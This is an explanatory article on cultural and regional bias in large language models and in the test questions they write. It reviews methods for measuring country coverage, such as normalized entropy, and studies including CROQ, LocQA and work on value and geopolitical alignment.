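# Cultural and regional bias in language models and in the questions they write

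## What cultural and regional bias means for a model that writes questions

Cultural and regional bias in large language models is their tendency to favour some countries, customs and values when a request leaves the choice open. For example, a model has to choose a location for a story set "in a village" and the cuisines for twenty quiz questions about food. Researchers have mostly studied this tendency in answers, but it can also shape the questions that models write for quizzes, surveys and tests of other models. It is harder to notice in questions because it shows across a whole set, and someone who reads only one good question about Siena has no reason to suspect it.

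### How a model produces text

A large language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. A country name can take several steps. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, give the example of "Uganda", which one model splits into "U", "g" and "anda". They measured how probable ten models made each country after openings such as "I live in". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan. A user would see Pakistan once for every nine Canadas, on average, if the procedure sampled in proportion to the probabilities, but would never see it if the procedure always picked the more probable of the two.

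The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which does little beyond continuing text and may well follow a bare question with another question. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, therefore put a few solved examples before every question they gave to base models, and discarded any answer that repeated a country from the examples.

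Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers written by people or other models. In later steps, people or automatic graders score the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A regional preference could come from the web text, the much smaller set of example answers, or the graders' scores.

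### Three things that go by one name

Writers on the subject use "cultural bias" for at least three different faults.

Uneven regional coverage is about how a model's output is distributed across countries. Suppose a model writes a quiz on world festivals that includes the question "Which Italian city holds the Palio, a horse race run twice each summer?" The question is fine on its own, but the quiz may be flawed if thirty of its hundred questions are about Italy and none are about Africa.

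Value emphasis is what the output treats as important. A survey item might read, "How important is it for young adults to live independently of their parents?" The item names no country, but it asks respondents to rate independence. Another writer might have asked how important it is for grown children to live close enough to look after their parents. Researchers have measured a similar lean, at least in models' answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models on behalf of people in ten countries and compared the 840 responses with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. The responses were on average more individualist than the survey data, with the largest gap for Nigeria. Japan was the only country for which the responses were less individualist than the survey data.

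A model that is less accurate about some places can make factual errors in the questions it writes about them. For example, it might write "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and record "Dar es Salaam" as the correct answer, when the capital is Dodoma. CulturalBench, which Fernandez de Landa and colleagues review, is a set of multiple-choice questions that people wrote about 45 world regions. In 2025, models scored far below humans on it, particularly on under-represented regions.

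These faults can occur separately. A test with exactly one question per country has perfect coverage, but every question could still assume that individual choice is the highest good. Thin coverage also doesn't always mean poor accuracy. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) compared two question-answering models on questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. The model trained on Telugu questions did about equally well on questions about Asia and about Europe. The model trained on English questions and machine translations of them did almost 20 percentage points worse on Asia. But the two models scored about the same on some groups of questions, including those about Africa, and the paper concluded that a region can be scarce in the training questions without lowering scores on that region.

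### Why models write tests, and where a preference gets in

People used to write nearly all test questions for models by hand, which is slow, and the tests soon become outdated. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then reproduce the answers. Models also now score near the maximum on many older tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish between them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Silencer* that users now want tests for their own tasks, and that human annotators are expensive.

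*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) offers one remedy, a tool that takes a description of a behaviour and generates scenarios to test for it. Anthropic, the AI company that released the tool, reported that designing, refining and generating tests of four behaviours took only a few days. The scenarios also differ from run to run, so a later model has no fixed list to memorise.

Using language models to write test questions was common before tools like this appeared. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from conference papers published up to 2024. Models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2 percent of the tests, and 47.5 percent used synthetic examples to increase their size. The share is probably higher now.

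The usual quality checks cover one question at a time, so they can miss a regional skew across a whole test. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model build 16 tests of 200 items each from existing datasets. On average, human reviewers passed 98 to 100 percent of the items they checked for correctness, fit with the evidence and fit with the task. A test could pass all three checks even if half its questions were about a single country.

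A preference can enter such a test at three points.

Bias can enter first through the choice of subject. In the usual method, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the generator (the model that writes the test) first lists attributes such as "topic", with possible values such as "sports". A program then draws random combinations from the list, and the generator writes a question for each, so the test leaves out any subject missing from the list. If the values under "festival" are Christmas, Halloween, Diwali and Oktoberfest, the test won't include a question about Timkat, the Ethiopian feast of Epiphany, however many combinations the program draws.

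A question's wording can favor one culture even when its subject is universal. "How early should parents start saving for a child's college education?" assumes that families pay for college, which is a much stranger assumption in Germany than in the United States. Counting country names would not detect this bias because the question mentions no place.

Bias can also affect the reference answer, which a grader uses to mark other models' answers. On the Tanzanian question above, a model that correctly answers "Dodoma" loses a point. Some errors are less clear-cut. The reference answer to "What do people normally eat for breakfast?" may be accurate for one country and wrong for most others. Yuan and colleagues use much the same division (question domain, language style, wrong labels) to explain generator self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test it wrote.

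### Measuring the spread over countries

Coverage is the easiest of the three faults to count. A person or a second model labels each answer or question with the country it concerns, and the labels give three simple measures. The first is a country's share of mentions, which is its mentions divided by all mentions. The second is the number of distinct countries mentioned. The third is normalized entropy, which describes how evenly the mentions are spread over the countries that appear.

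Entropy is a quantity from information theory. If the countries have shares p₁ to pₙ, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

and normalized entropy is H divided by ln n, the logarithm of the number of places. The division puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

If 100 answers split 70/10/10/10 over four countries, the country with 70 contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 to the entropy, and each country with 10 contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. The total is 0.940. Dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives a normalized entropy of about 0.68. An even split gives 1.

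| Split of 100 answers | Countries | Entropy (H) | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 each | 4 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 70, and three with 10 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 70, and six with 5 | 7 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| 82, and nine with 2 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

The last row has the most countries of the four and the least even distribution. This happens with real models. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in English, the questions in CROQ, their dataset of open cultural questions. The base version's answers included 109 places, with a normalized entropy of 0.78, while the post-trained version's answers included 174, with an entropy of 0.66. Many countries with one or two mentions each raise the count but barely make the distribution more even.

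Both measures need to be interpreted with care. The number of distinct countries grows with the number of usable answers, and the base version gave no usable answer for 354 of 1,320 questions, compared with 14 for the post-trained version. Normalized entropy can fall even when answers are spread more widely, as the third row of the table shows. Splitting the remaining 30 answers among six countries instead of three raises H, but it raises the divisor by a larger proportion, so the normalized score falls.

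One can check for this by multiplying each score by the logarithm of its own country count, which gives the unnormalized score, H, assuming that logarithm was the divisor. For Llama-3.1-8B, H fell from 3.66 to 3.40, so the answers did become more concentrated. For Google's Gemma-2-27B, the normalized score also fell after post-training, from 0.77 to 0.73, but the country count rose from 80 to 154 and H rose from 3.37 to 3.68, so by this measure the answers became more spread out.

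Entropy also doesn't show which countries are most common. A set with seventy answers about Japan has the same entropy, 0.68, as one with seventy about Malawi, so each country's share has to be reported too.

### What "even" should mean

A normalized entropy of 1 means that every country in the count gets an equal share of the questions. Treating this as the standard is a choice, and a rather odd one, since it gives Nauru as many questions as India.

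Suppose a model writes 100 questions in English about everyday life around the world, and 18 of them concern India. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations got an equal share, India would get about half a question, so 18 is some 35 times too many. If shares followed population, 18 would be almost exactly right. If they followed the number of English speakers, 18 would be about double India's share, since its 2011 census counted roughly 129 million English speakers, out of some 1.5 billion worldwide. If the same questions were translated into Hindi and shares followed the number of Hindi speakers, 18 would be far too few, because nearly all Hindi speakers live in India.

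Schwöbel and colleagues compared the share a model predicts for each country with the country's share of the world's English speakers, because their models had learned from English text, whereas earlier work on gender and race had assumed equal shares. They count a country as "erased" when its share of English speakers is more than three times its predicted share. Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers as Canada, so GPT-2's nine-to-one preference for Canada is off by a factor of about 35, compared with nine if equal shares were assumed. Of the 127 countries in the study, 105 were not erased in any of the ten models, while Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were erased in all ten.

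The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the standard. Speaker numbers are often self-reported, mix fluent speakers with people who know a little, and are missing for many countries, especially in central Africa. A country without a figure cannot count as erased. The factor of three is also a mathematical convenience, and a stricter threshold would lengthen the list.

A test meant to predict how well a model will serve its users could instead match the questions users ask. Faisal and colleagues mapped the people, places and organisations named in several sets of questions, and judged Natural Questions, which Google built from real searches, the most representative of English speakers. It left out the fewest countries, and 80 percent of its references were to countries where English is widely spoken. But searches come from people with internet access, and even in this set the size of a country's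 economy predicted its mentions better than its population did. The researchers thought that wealth ideally should not matter, but they acknowledged in a footnote that the attention to rich Western countries might reflect what people everywhere are interested in. If it does, user demand is the right standard. But people may ask about rich countries because those are the ones they have heard about, in which case a test that copies the demand also copies the inequality behind it. Search logs don't show which explanation is right, and Faisal and colleagues declined to offer a single score of representativeness.

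Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that every such judgement needs a standard. Calling something erased means comparing the output with a better alternative, and deciding what is "better" is a moral judgement about which patterns a system should not repeat. Their definition also depends on what the output was supposed to cover. A summary is not at fault for leaving out nationalities that the original never mentioned. By the same reasoning, a quiz on Basque cooking doesn't need to cover Peru, but a quiz on "world food" should cover it to some extent, and how much depends on the standard.

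Reports can at least make the choice of weighting visible. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, faced the same problem with languages and weighted each one by its number of speakers raised to a power τ. With τ = 1, a language with 100 million speakers counts a hundred times as much as one with a million. With τ = 0.5 it counts ten times as much, and with τ = 0 the two count the same. Most of the technologies they examined looked substantially better at τ = 1 than at τ = 0, although the systems were identical. As τ fell, the priorities for improvement also shifted, from Mandarin and Hindi towards Amharic and Yoruba in the middle of the range, and then towards North Sami and Warlpiri at the low end. *GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks the progress of language technology, publishes the averages for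 τ = 1 and τ = 0 side by side. A report on the regional balance of a set of questions could do the same with countries.

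## Which countries models choose when none is named

Researchers find a model's default country by giving it a prompt that needs a country but doesn't name one, then recording which country the model chooses. The choice depends heavily on the language of the prompt. A question in Hindi, for instance, usually gets an answer about India. The next most common foreign country varies with the subject and with how strongly the prompt pushes the model towards a single place. Models helped draft the questions in some of these studies, but the researchers measured only which countries appeared in the models' answers and short stories, not which countries model-written questions favour.

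### Japan, the United States and the country of the language

For CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), Fernandez de Landa and colleagues divided culture into 11 topics and 66 subtopics, with 20 questions for each subtopic, or 1,320 in all. Translation brought the total to 31,680 across 24 languages. The questions are short, such as "What traditional dances exist?" and "What rivers influence settlements?" Each one left out the place and was followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then read every answer and listed up to five places it mentioned.

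Most references were to a country where the prompt's language is official (an "own-country" reference). The share ranged from 43 percent for Command-R to 78 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Made in | Own country | Japan | United States | China | No usable place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 78% | 811 | 944 | 237 | 1,136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 | 473 | 1,853 |
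| Claude 3.5 Haiku | US | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 | 560 | 2,063 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 | 524 | 887 |
| Command-R | Canada | 43% | 936 | 2,064 | 512 | 4,815 |
| Magistral Small | France | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 | 560 | 2,485 |
| Qwen3-Next | China | 71% | 1,861 | 483 | 434 | 1,502 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 | 608 | 877 |

The columns for Japan, the United States and China leave out prompts in each country's own language. The paper says in one place that six models prefer Japan and in another that five do. The counts support five, with Gemini tied and GPT-4o-mini and Command-R naming the United States more often. The most surprising results are from the two Chinese models, which did not simply favor their makers' country. Qwen named Japan more than four times as often as China, and DeepSeek more than three times as often.

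Japan's overall lead is partly due to how mentions are counted. Across all eight models, Japan has 13,261 mentions and the United States 9,518, a lead of 39 percent. But the American total excludes English prompts, because the United States counts as one of that language's own countries, while Japan's total includes 2,893 mentions from English prompts. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, where neither country has a home advantage, Japan leads by 18 percent, with 10,368 mentions to 8,782. Each country leads in 11 of those languages, and Chinese and Russian prompts account for most of the remaining gap.

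The English prompts are the best evidence for a preference for Japan. English should favour the United States if any language does, but the models named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

English had the lowest share of own-country references, at 31 percent, followed by Russian at 36. Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, had the highest, at 83 percent. On average, a model named 157 different places in English and 38 in Amharic, and the number tends to rise with the amount of web text in a language. The number also varied widely between models. In Hindi, Claude named 18 places and DeepSeek 107.

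Models don't refer equally often to all the countries that share a language. The United States, India and the United Kingdom accounted for all but 177 of the 3,223 own-country references in English, leaving those 177 for all other English-speaking countries, including Nigeria, Canada and Australia. Brazil accounted for 80 percent of the own-country references in Portuguese, and Mexico for 41 percent of those in Spanish.

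The ranking also changes with the topic. The United States overtakes Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan falls to third or fourth place on politics and history. Greece stands out on beliefs, China on politics and France on history, while South Korea comes third on media and entertainment. The overall totals therefore depend on the mix of topics. CROQ has nine subtopics on the arts and four on health, and Japan's share would probably be smaller if it had twice as many questions about politics.

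### How much the design of CROQ matters

CROQ's instruction tells the model to choose a place, which people rarely do when they ask a chatbot a question. Without that instruction, a model asked what people eat for breakfast might answer in general terms or cover several countries, and the instruction discourages both.

The closest test of what such an instruction does is Wang and Suresh's *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026). They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short legal and administrative topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. In a third of the runs they added no instruction, and in another third they told the model to give only one answer. An annotator who couldn't see which model wrote each response labelled all 2,520 by hand.

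With no instruction, the American models used US rules in 29 percent of their English responses, and about 70 percent of the responses compared several countries or stayed general. When the models were told to give one answer, the share using US rules rose to 70 percent. Forcing a choice can therefore make a default look much stronger than it is in ordinary use.

Wang and Suresh's instruction also changed which countries appeared. In the American models' English responses, the share for countries other than the United States and China rose from under 1 percent to 21 percent. Among English responses that settled on one country, the US share fell from 96 to 76 percent for the American models and rose from 63 to 90 percent for the Chinese ones. CROQ's ranking of countries might therefore change without its instruction. This is only weak evidence, because Wang and Suresh asked about laws and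 public services, and their instruction didn't mention a place.

*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models from the United States, China, France and Canada, in 13 languages, for a short text about "a person having dinner". Similar prompts covered drinks, clothing, books, music and transport, and each model answered each prompt 500 times. A program then picked out the dishes, songs and other items in the texts and looked up their countries of origin in Wikidata, a public database.

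The countries also varied with the language of the prompt. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 8.9 percent of the items in its Japanese texts came from Japan, and 5.6 percent of those in its Turkish texts came from Turkey. The shares are small because items such as rice or a bus have no single country of origin. In English, though, Italy led with 3.8 percent, followed by Mexico with 0.8 percent and the United States with 0.4 percent, and no items came from Japan. Even in German, Italian items were slightly more common than German ones.

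The same Llama model named Japan 407 times and the United States 391 times when answering CROQ's questions in English. Its preference for Japan evidently doesn't carry over to every task, so it's hard to describe the model as having one default country. The tasks themselves may explain the difference, though this is a guess. A question about a place with notable traditions may lead to a well-known example such as Japan, while a story about dinner may only lead to a familiar dish such as pasta.

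CROQ's use of a judge model is a smaller concern. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the eight models tested, but finding place names is fairly easy, and it was right on 98 percent of the 264 items checked by hand. But that check covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque. The judge found no usable place in 31 percent of the Hausa answers and 16 percent of the Hindi ones, and nobody checked whether the answers or the judge caused this.

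GPT-5.1 drafted CROQ's questions, and people then removed repetitions and accidental references to places. That review would catch a word like "kimono", but it wouldn't correct a bias in the questions' topics. Several of them ("What legends explain the land?", "What historical tours exist?") read like headings in a travel guide, which may favour countries that are popular with tourists. Repeating the procedure with questions written by people would show whether this affects which countries models choose.

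### Facts that depend on an unstated country

The correct answer to "What is the national emergency phone number?" depends on the country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built a test called LocQA from 44 such questions. They translated the questions into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country, 20 of them in Spanish. Then they asked 32 models the questions without instructing them to choose a place.

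Their first measure is for a lean towards the United States:

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of questions for which the model's response includes the US answer. P_exp is the share expected from coincidence, because other countries often have the same answer as the United States. If 8 of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries in the set used 911 as their emergency number, the expected value for that question would be 0.4, and a model that answered "911" would score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The researchers average these scores over the questions in each language and then over the 11 non-English languages.

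The second measure compares countries that share a language. For a country c,

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

P_obs(c) is the country's share of all the matches between the model's responses and the correct answers in that language. P_exp(c) is the share it would have if the responses followed the dataset. If Bolivia should get 5 percent of the matches and gets 4 percent, its score is 0.8. A score above 1 means the model favours the country. The researchers average the scores' distances from 1 to get one figure per model.

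US answers appeared in 50 percent of responses, against an expected 26 percent, so the average B_US was 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. In 6.5 percent of responses, the US answer replaced the local one altogether. For example, when asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date for the US constitution, 17 September 1787. In another 8.7 percent, the model picked an answer that was valid in some countries with that language but was also the US answer.

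The largest group, 17.5 percent, gave the right local answer and added the American one. This is a much milder fault, and the formula arguably penalises it too heavily. Asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, one model said that it depended on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. This response counts towards US bias, and would count equally towards Japanese bias if LocQA measured it. A model that often lists several countries will therefore get a higher US bias score, even if it doesn't particularly favour the United States.

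Among countries with a common language, the models generally favoured larger ones. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. A country's score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the number of people who speak the language there. The number of speakers explains 41 percent of the variation between countries, which leaves more than half unexplained. Spain, for instance, stood out as over-represented even though it has fewer people than Colombia.

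The two kinds of bias appeared on different subjects.

| Subject | US answer expected | US answer observed | US bias (B_US) | Regional distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 10% | 41% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Language | 46% | 69% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Holidays and calendar | 47% | 67% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Leisure and culture | 31% | 38% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Law | 54% | 59% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Models gave US answers to questions about government and infrastructure, but for questions about leisure they gave answers from the most populous countries where the language is spoken. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models don't default to the US on cultural topics but favour countries with large populations. This describes the pattern but doesn't really explain it, and there may be a simpler explanation in the questions.

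Several of the government questions sound American. "When was the declaration of independence signed?" comes close to naming the US document, and a literal translation into Indonesian or Italian keeps that hint. US bias can also show more in these questions because few other countries share the US answers.

The leisure category has only three questions, which ask about the retirement age, the average number of children, and whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup. France is the only French-speaking country in the set that has won the men's World Cup, and Brazil is the only Portuguese-speaking one. A model that answers with the famous winner leaves out every other country, and the winners are mostly large countries. This one question could account for a good part of the 0.69. The law questions don't fit a simple contrast between government and leisure either, since their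 US bias was the lowest of all.

Models still occasionally give American answers when the prompt names another country. When the researchers added a line such as "Locale: Mexico", the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes were US answers.

### The language of the prompt against the origin of the model

CROQ and LocQA both suggest that language matters more than the model's country of origin. Kim and Kim (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*. They chose four models of similar size, each built mainly around one language: Bllossom (Korean), Qwen1.5 (Chinese), Rakuten (Japanese) and Llama 3 (English). Every model answered 70 factual questions in all four languages. If Qwen answers a question in Japanese with a fact about China, that counts as an effect of the model's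 origin, while a fact about Japan counts as an effect of the question's language.

In the human grading, answers matched the country of the language more often than the country of the model in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language where the two countries differed. On average, 48 percent of answers matched the country of the language and 18 percent matched the country of the model. Qwen, asked in English, gave American answers 56 percent of the time and Chinese ones 9 percent. The exception was Bllossom, which gave Korean answers 49 percent of the time and Japanese ones 46 percent when asked in Japanese.

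The questions, though, asked about "your country", as in "What is your country's name?", which invited the model to take on a nationality. GPT-4, which the researchers tested separately, often replied that it was an AI and had no country. A judge model can also disagree widely with human graders when the task is harder than spotting place names. GPT-4o accepted 43 percent of Bllossom's Korean answers as facts about Korea, while the human graders accepted 87 percent.

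Wang and Suresh got similar results without the "your country" wording. When they required a single answer in English, the Chinese models applied US rules 81 percent of the time and Chinese rules less than 1 percent. The American models, asked in Chinese, applied Chinese rules 59 percent of the time and never American ones. The effect also appears in longer texts. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages, and the characters in both the Spanish and the Portuguese stories came mostly from Latin America.

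It isn't obvious that this should count as a bias. Someone who asks in Basque about local dances probably wants to hear about the Basque Country, and an answer about Japan would be less useful. Guessing the country from the language works less well when the language is spoken in many countries or its speakers have moved abroad. A Chinese student in Canada who asks about income tax in Chinese may get an answer about the wrong country's tax system. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location or say which country its answer covers. That would suit legal advice but is less practical for a story, which has to be set somewhere.

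### Defaults within one country

Even an answer about the right country can favour one part of it. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions of India about everyday customs, such as the usual gift for new parents (jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, clothes in the east and west). All five regions had a clear answer to 132 of the questions, but they gave the same answer to only 52 of those.

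The researchers then turned 79 questions whose answers differed by region into multiple-choice items. They gave these to eight models 30 times each, without saying which region each option came from. A model with no regional preference would have chosen each region's answer about 20 percent of the time. Every model chose answers from Central India (25 to 29 percent) and North India (22 to 26 percent) more often than that. The models chose Western India's answers 13 to 18 percent of the time, and the east's only slightly more often.

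The researchers point to the dominance of Hindi, which people speak mainly in the north and centre. Hindi has far more text on the web than languages such as Assamese or Kannada, and models split words from the less common languages into less meaningful pieces. The researchers' third reason, the influence of Bollywood, is less convincing geographically, because the Hindi film industry is based in Mumbai, in western India, the region the models chose least. The study didn't test any of these explanations, and it had only five participants per region, so its picture of local custom is rough.

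### Why "Western bias" is too simple

Results like these only partly support the common summary of "Western bias". LocQA found a clear lean towards US answers in languages other than English, and the United States came second in CROQ. But in CROQ, Japan had more mentions outside its own language than France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom combined (13,261 against 9,778), and India and China were both ahead of France. Zhao and colleagues also concluded that their results were too complex to describe as a general bias towards Western culture.

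Models don't favor all Western countries equally. In LocQA's English questions, the United States was over-represented, while Australia and New Zealand were under-represented. The preference for the United States extends to spelling and vocabulary. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that models mostly write American English when the prompt doesn't specify a variety, and sometimes do so even when it asks for British English.

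Wealth and fame fit Japan and might seem to be a better summary. An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), found a strong link with wealth, but in how models rate named places rather than in which countries they choose. It asked models to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on qualities including the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of the residents. Poorer places, including most of Africa, got lower ratings. The ratings rose with infant survival, the study's stand-in for living conditions, with a rank correlation of up to 0.70.

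Rating a country's people low and leaving the country out are different faults, so a model that refused to rate anyone's intelligence might still never set a story in Malawi. In CROQ, Egypt is the only African country among the twelve with published counts, and outside Arabic it had 1,280 mentions, about a tenth of Japan's. Wealth alone doesn't explain the ranking, because India had more mentions than either France or Italy, which are both much richer.

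## Whether a model's values follow its country of origin

The maker's country had little effect on which places a model named, but it could still affect the model's values, which companies shape more deliberately. The Chinese government requires models made in China to reflect socialist values, while American companies decide for themselves what their models should treat as harmful. Still, Chinese and American models hardly disagree on general moral questions. They often disagree about disputes between the two countries, but American models take China's side on some of them, and the Chinese models differ a lot among themselves.

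### Two questionnaires and twenty models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that people in both countries had already answered. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5. The second consists of 19 items from the World Values Survey that ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Each model answered every item 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

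Raw ratings are hard to compare, because some respondents give high numbers to everything. The researchers therefore standardised them: from each rating they subtracted the respondent's own average, then divided by the standard deviation of that respondent's ratings. They compared each model with each person by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

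Here a and b are the two lists of standardised ratings. The result is 1 if the lists have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model rates divorce 9, homosexuality 7, the death penalty 3 and benefit fraud 1. Its average is 5, so the ratings become +4, +2, −2 and −4. (This example skips dividing by the standard deviation, which doesn't change a cosine.) A person who gives 6, 5, 3 and 2 has an average of 4 and ends up with +2, +1, −1 and −2. Those are half the model's numbers, so the cosine similarity is 1. Another person gives 6, 2, 6 and 2, which become +2, −2, +2 and −2. Their similarity to the model is 8 / (√40 × √16), or 0.32.

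Once the averages are subtracted, the score is the same as an ordinary correlation coefficient. It reflects which actions a respondent finds more acceptable than others, but not how permissive the respondent is overall.

On the 19 survey items, both American and Chinese models were on average more similar to American respondents than to Chinese ones. The gap in similarity averaged 0.30 and differed by only 0.03 between American models (about 0.315) and Chinese ones (about 0.285). On the moral questionnaire, the gap was smaller, about 0.18, and the model's origin made no detectable difference. The survey figures cover only 15 of the 20 models because the other five, including GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, always refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion.

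Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was a Chinese national also had small effects. On the survey items, similarity was 0.042 higher when the language matched the respondent's nationality and 0.038 higher when the persona did. Haslett and colleagues call this only a slight correction, which slightly understates it. Switching from English to Chinese moves a model both towards Chinese respondents and away from American ones, so the gap narrows by about twice the coefficient. Changing both the language and the persona would narrow the 0.30 gap by about 0.16, or roughly half. By the same calculation, changing the maker would narrow it by 0.016.

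The American lean comes from a few subjects. On the moral questionnaire, leaving out the statements about care shrank the gap by about a third. The models and the American respondents rated care above everything else, while the Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. On the survey, homosexuality contributed most, about a tenth of the gap, followed by corporal punishment, casual sex and benefit fraud. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

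The moral questionnaire results call for some caution, because the average of all the Chinese answers was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This could happen if Americans resemble one another more than Chinese people do, in which case almost any sensible set of answers would look somewhat American. That can't fully explain why the models' answers were closer to Americans', since the gap was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. The survey items didn't have this problem.

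*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement with a different method. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible actions for each. Every action expressed one of ten basic values, such as benevolence, security or power. Five American and five Chinese models then chose among four actions at a time. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, and the counts correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models.

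That number probably overstates how alike the models are. The average choices of 47 people born in the United States also correlated at 0.99 with the models' choices. Some options may have been better advice regardless of who was choosing, and a test on which nearly everyone agrees can't show much about national differences.

### Political figures and national disputes

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures rather than to give opinions. The prompts, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", were in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated the writer's apparent view of the person from very negative to very positive. The researchers had tagged each figure with the causes he or she supported or opposed,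 and they averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags.

Both the prompt's language and the region of the model's maker affected the answers. The largest pattern in the data, which accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and prompts in English, French and Spanish produced answers towards the progressive end. American models answering in English gave more favourable answers about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

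That last comparison changes both the model's maker and the language, so it can't show how much each contributes. Every model also judged its own text, so a model that rates warm praise as neutral will seem less favourable towards a politician than it was.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two influences. Its current version covers five Chinese models, five American ones and Mistral Small from France, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study asked each model, in English and in Mandarin, whether it agreed or disagreed with statements about seven disputes, and whether it did so strongly. One statement is that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. A second version swaps "preserve" and "undermine". Scores run from −2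 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), and each model's score is the average over both versions, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero.

The five Chinese models averaged −0.75, and all were below zero. The American models averaged +0.12, with Gemini at −0.28 and GPT-4o-mini at +0.52. Asking in Mandarin instead of English moved all 11 models towards China by an average of 0.84, close to the 0.87 difference between the two groups. Asking in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so switching from English to another language explains little of the shift.

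| Dispute | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| Sanctions over Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Limits on chip exports | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| American tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Alternatives to the dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |

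All five American models leaned towards China's position on the dollar. On tariffs, GPT-5.3 scored −1.25, further towards China than any of the Chinese models. But "pro-China" is an odd label for this, because the tariff statement is about whether American tariffs on Chinese goods do more to protect economic security than to disrupt trade, and many American economists with no sympathy for Beijing would say they do more to disrupt trade.

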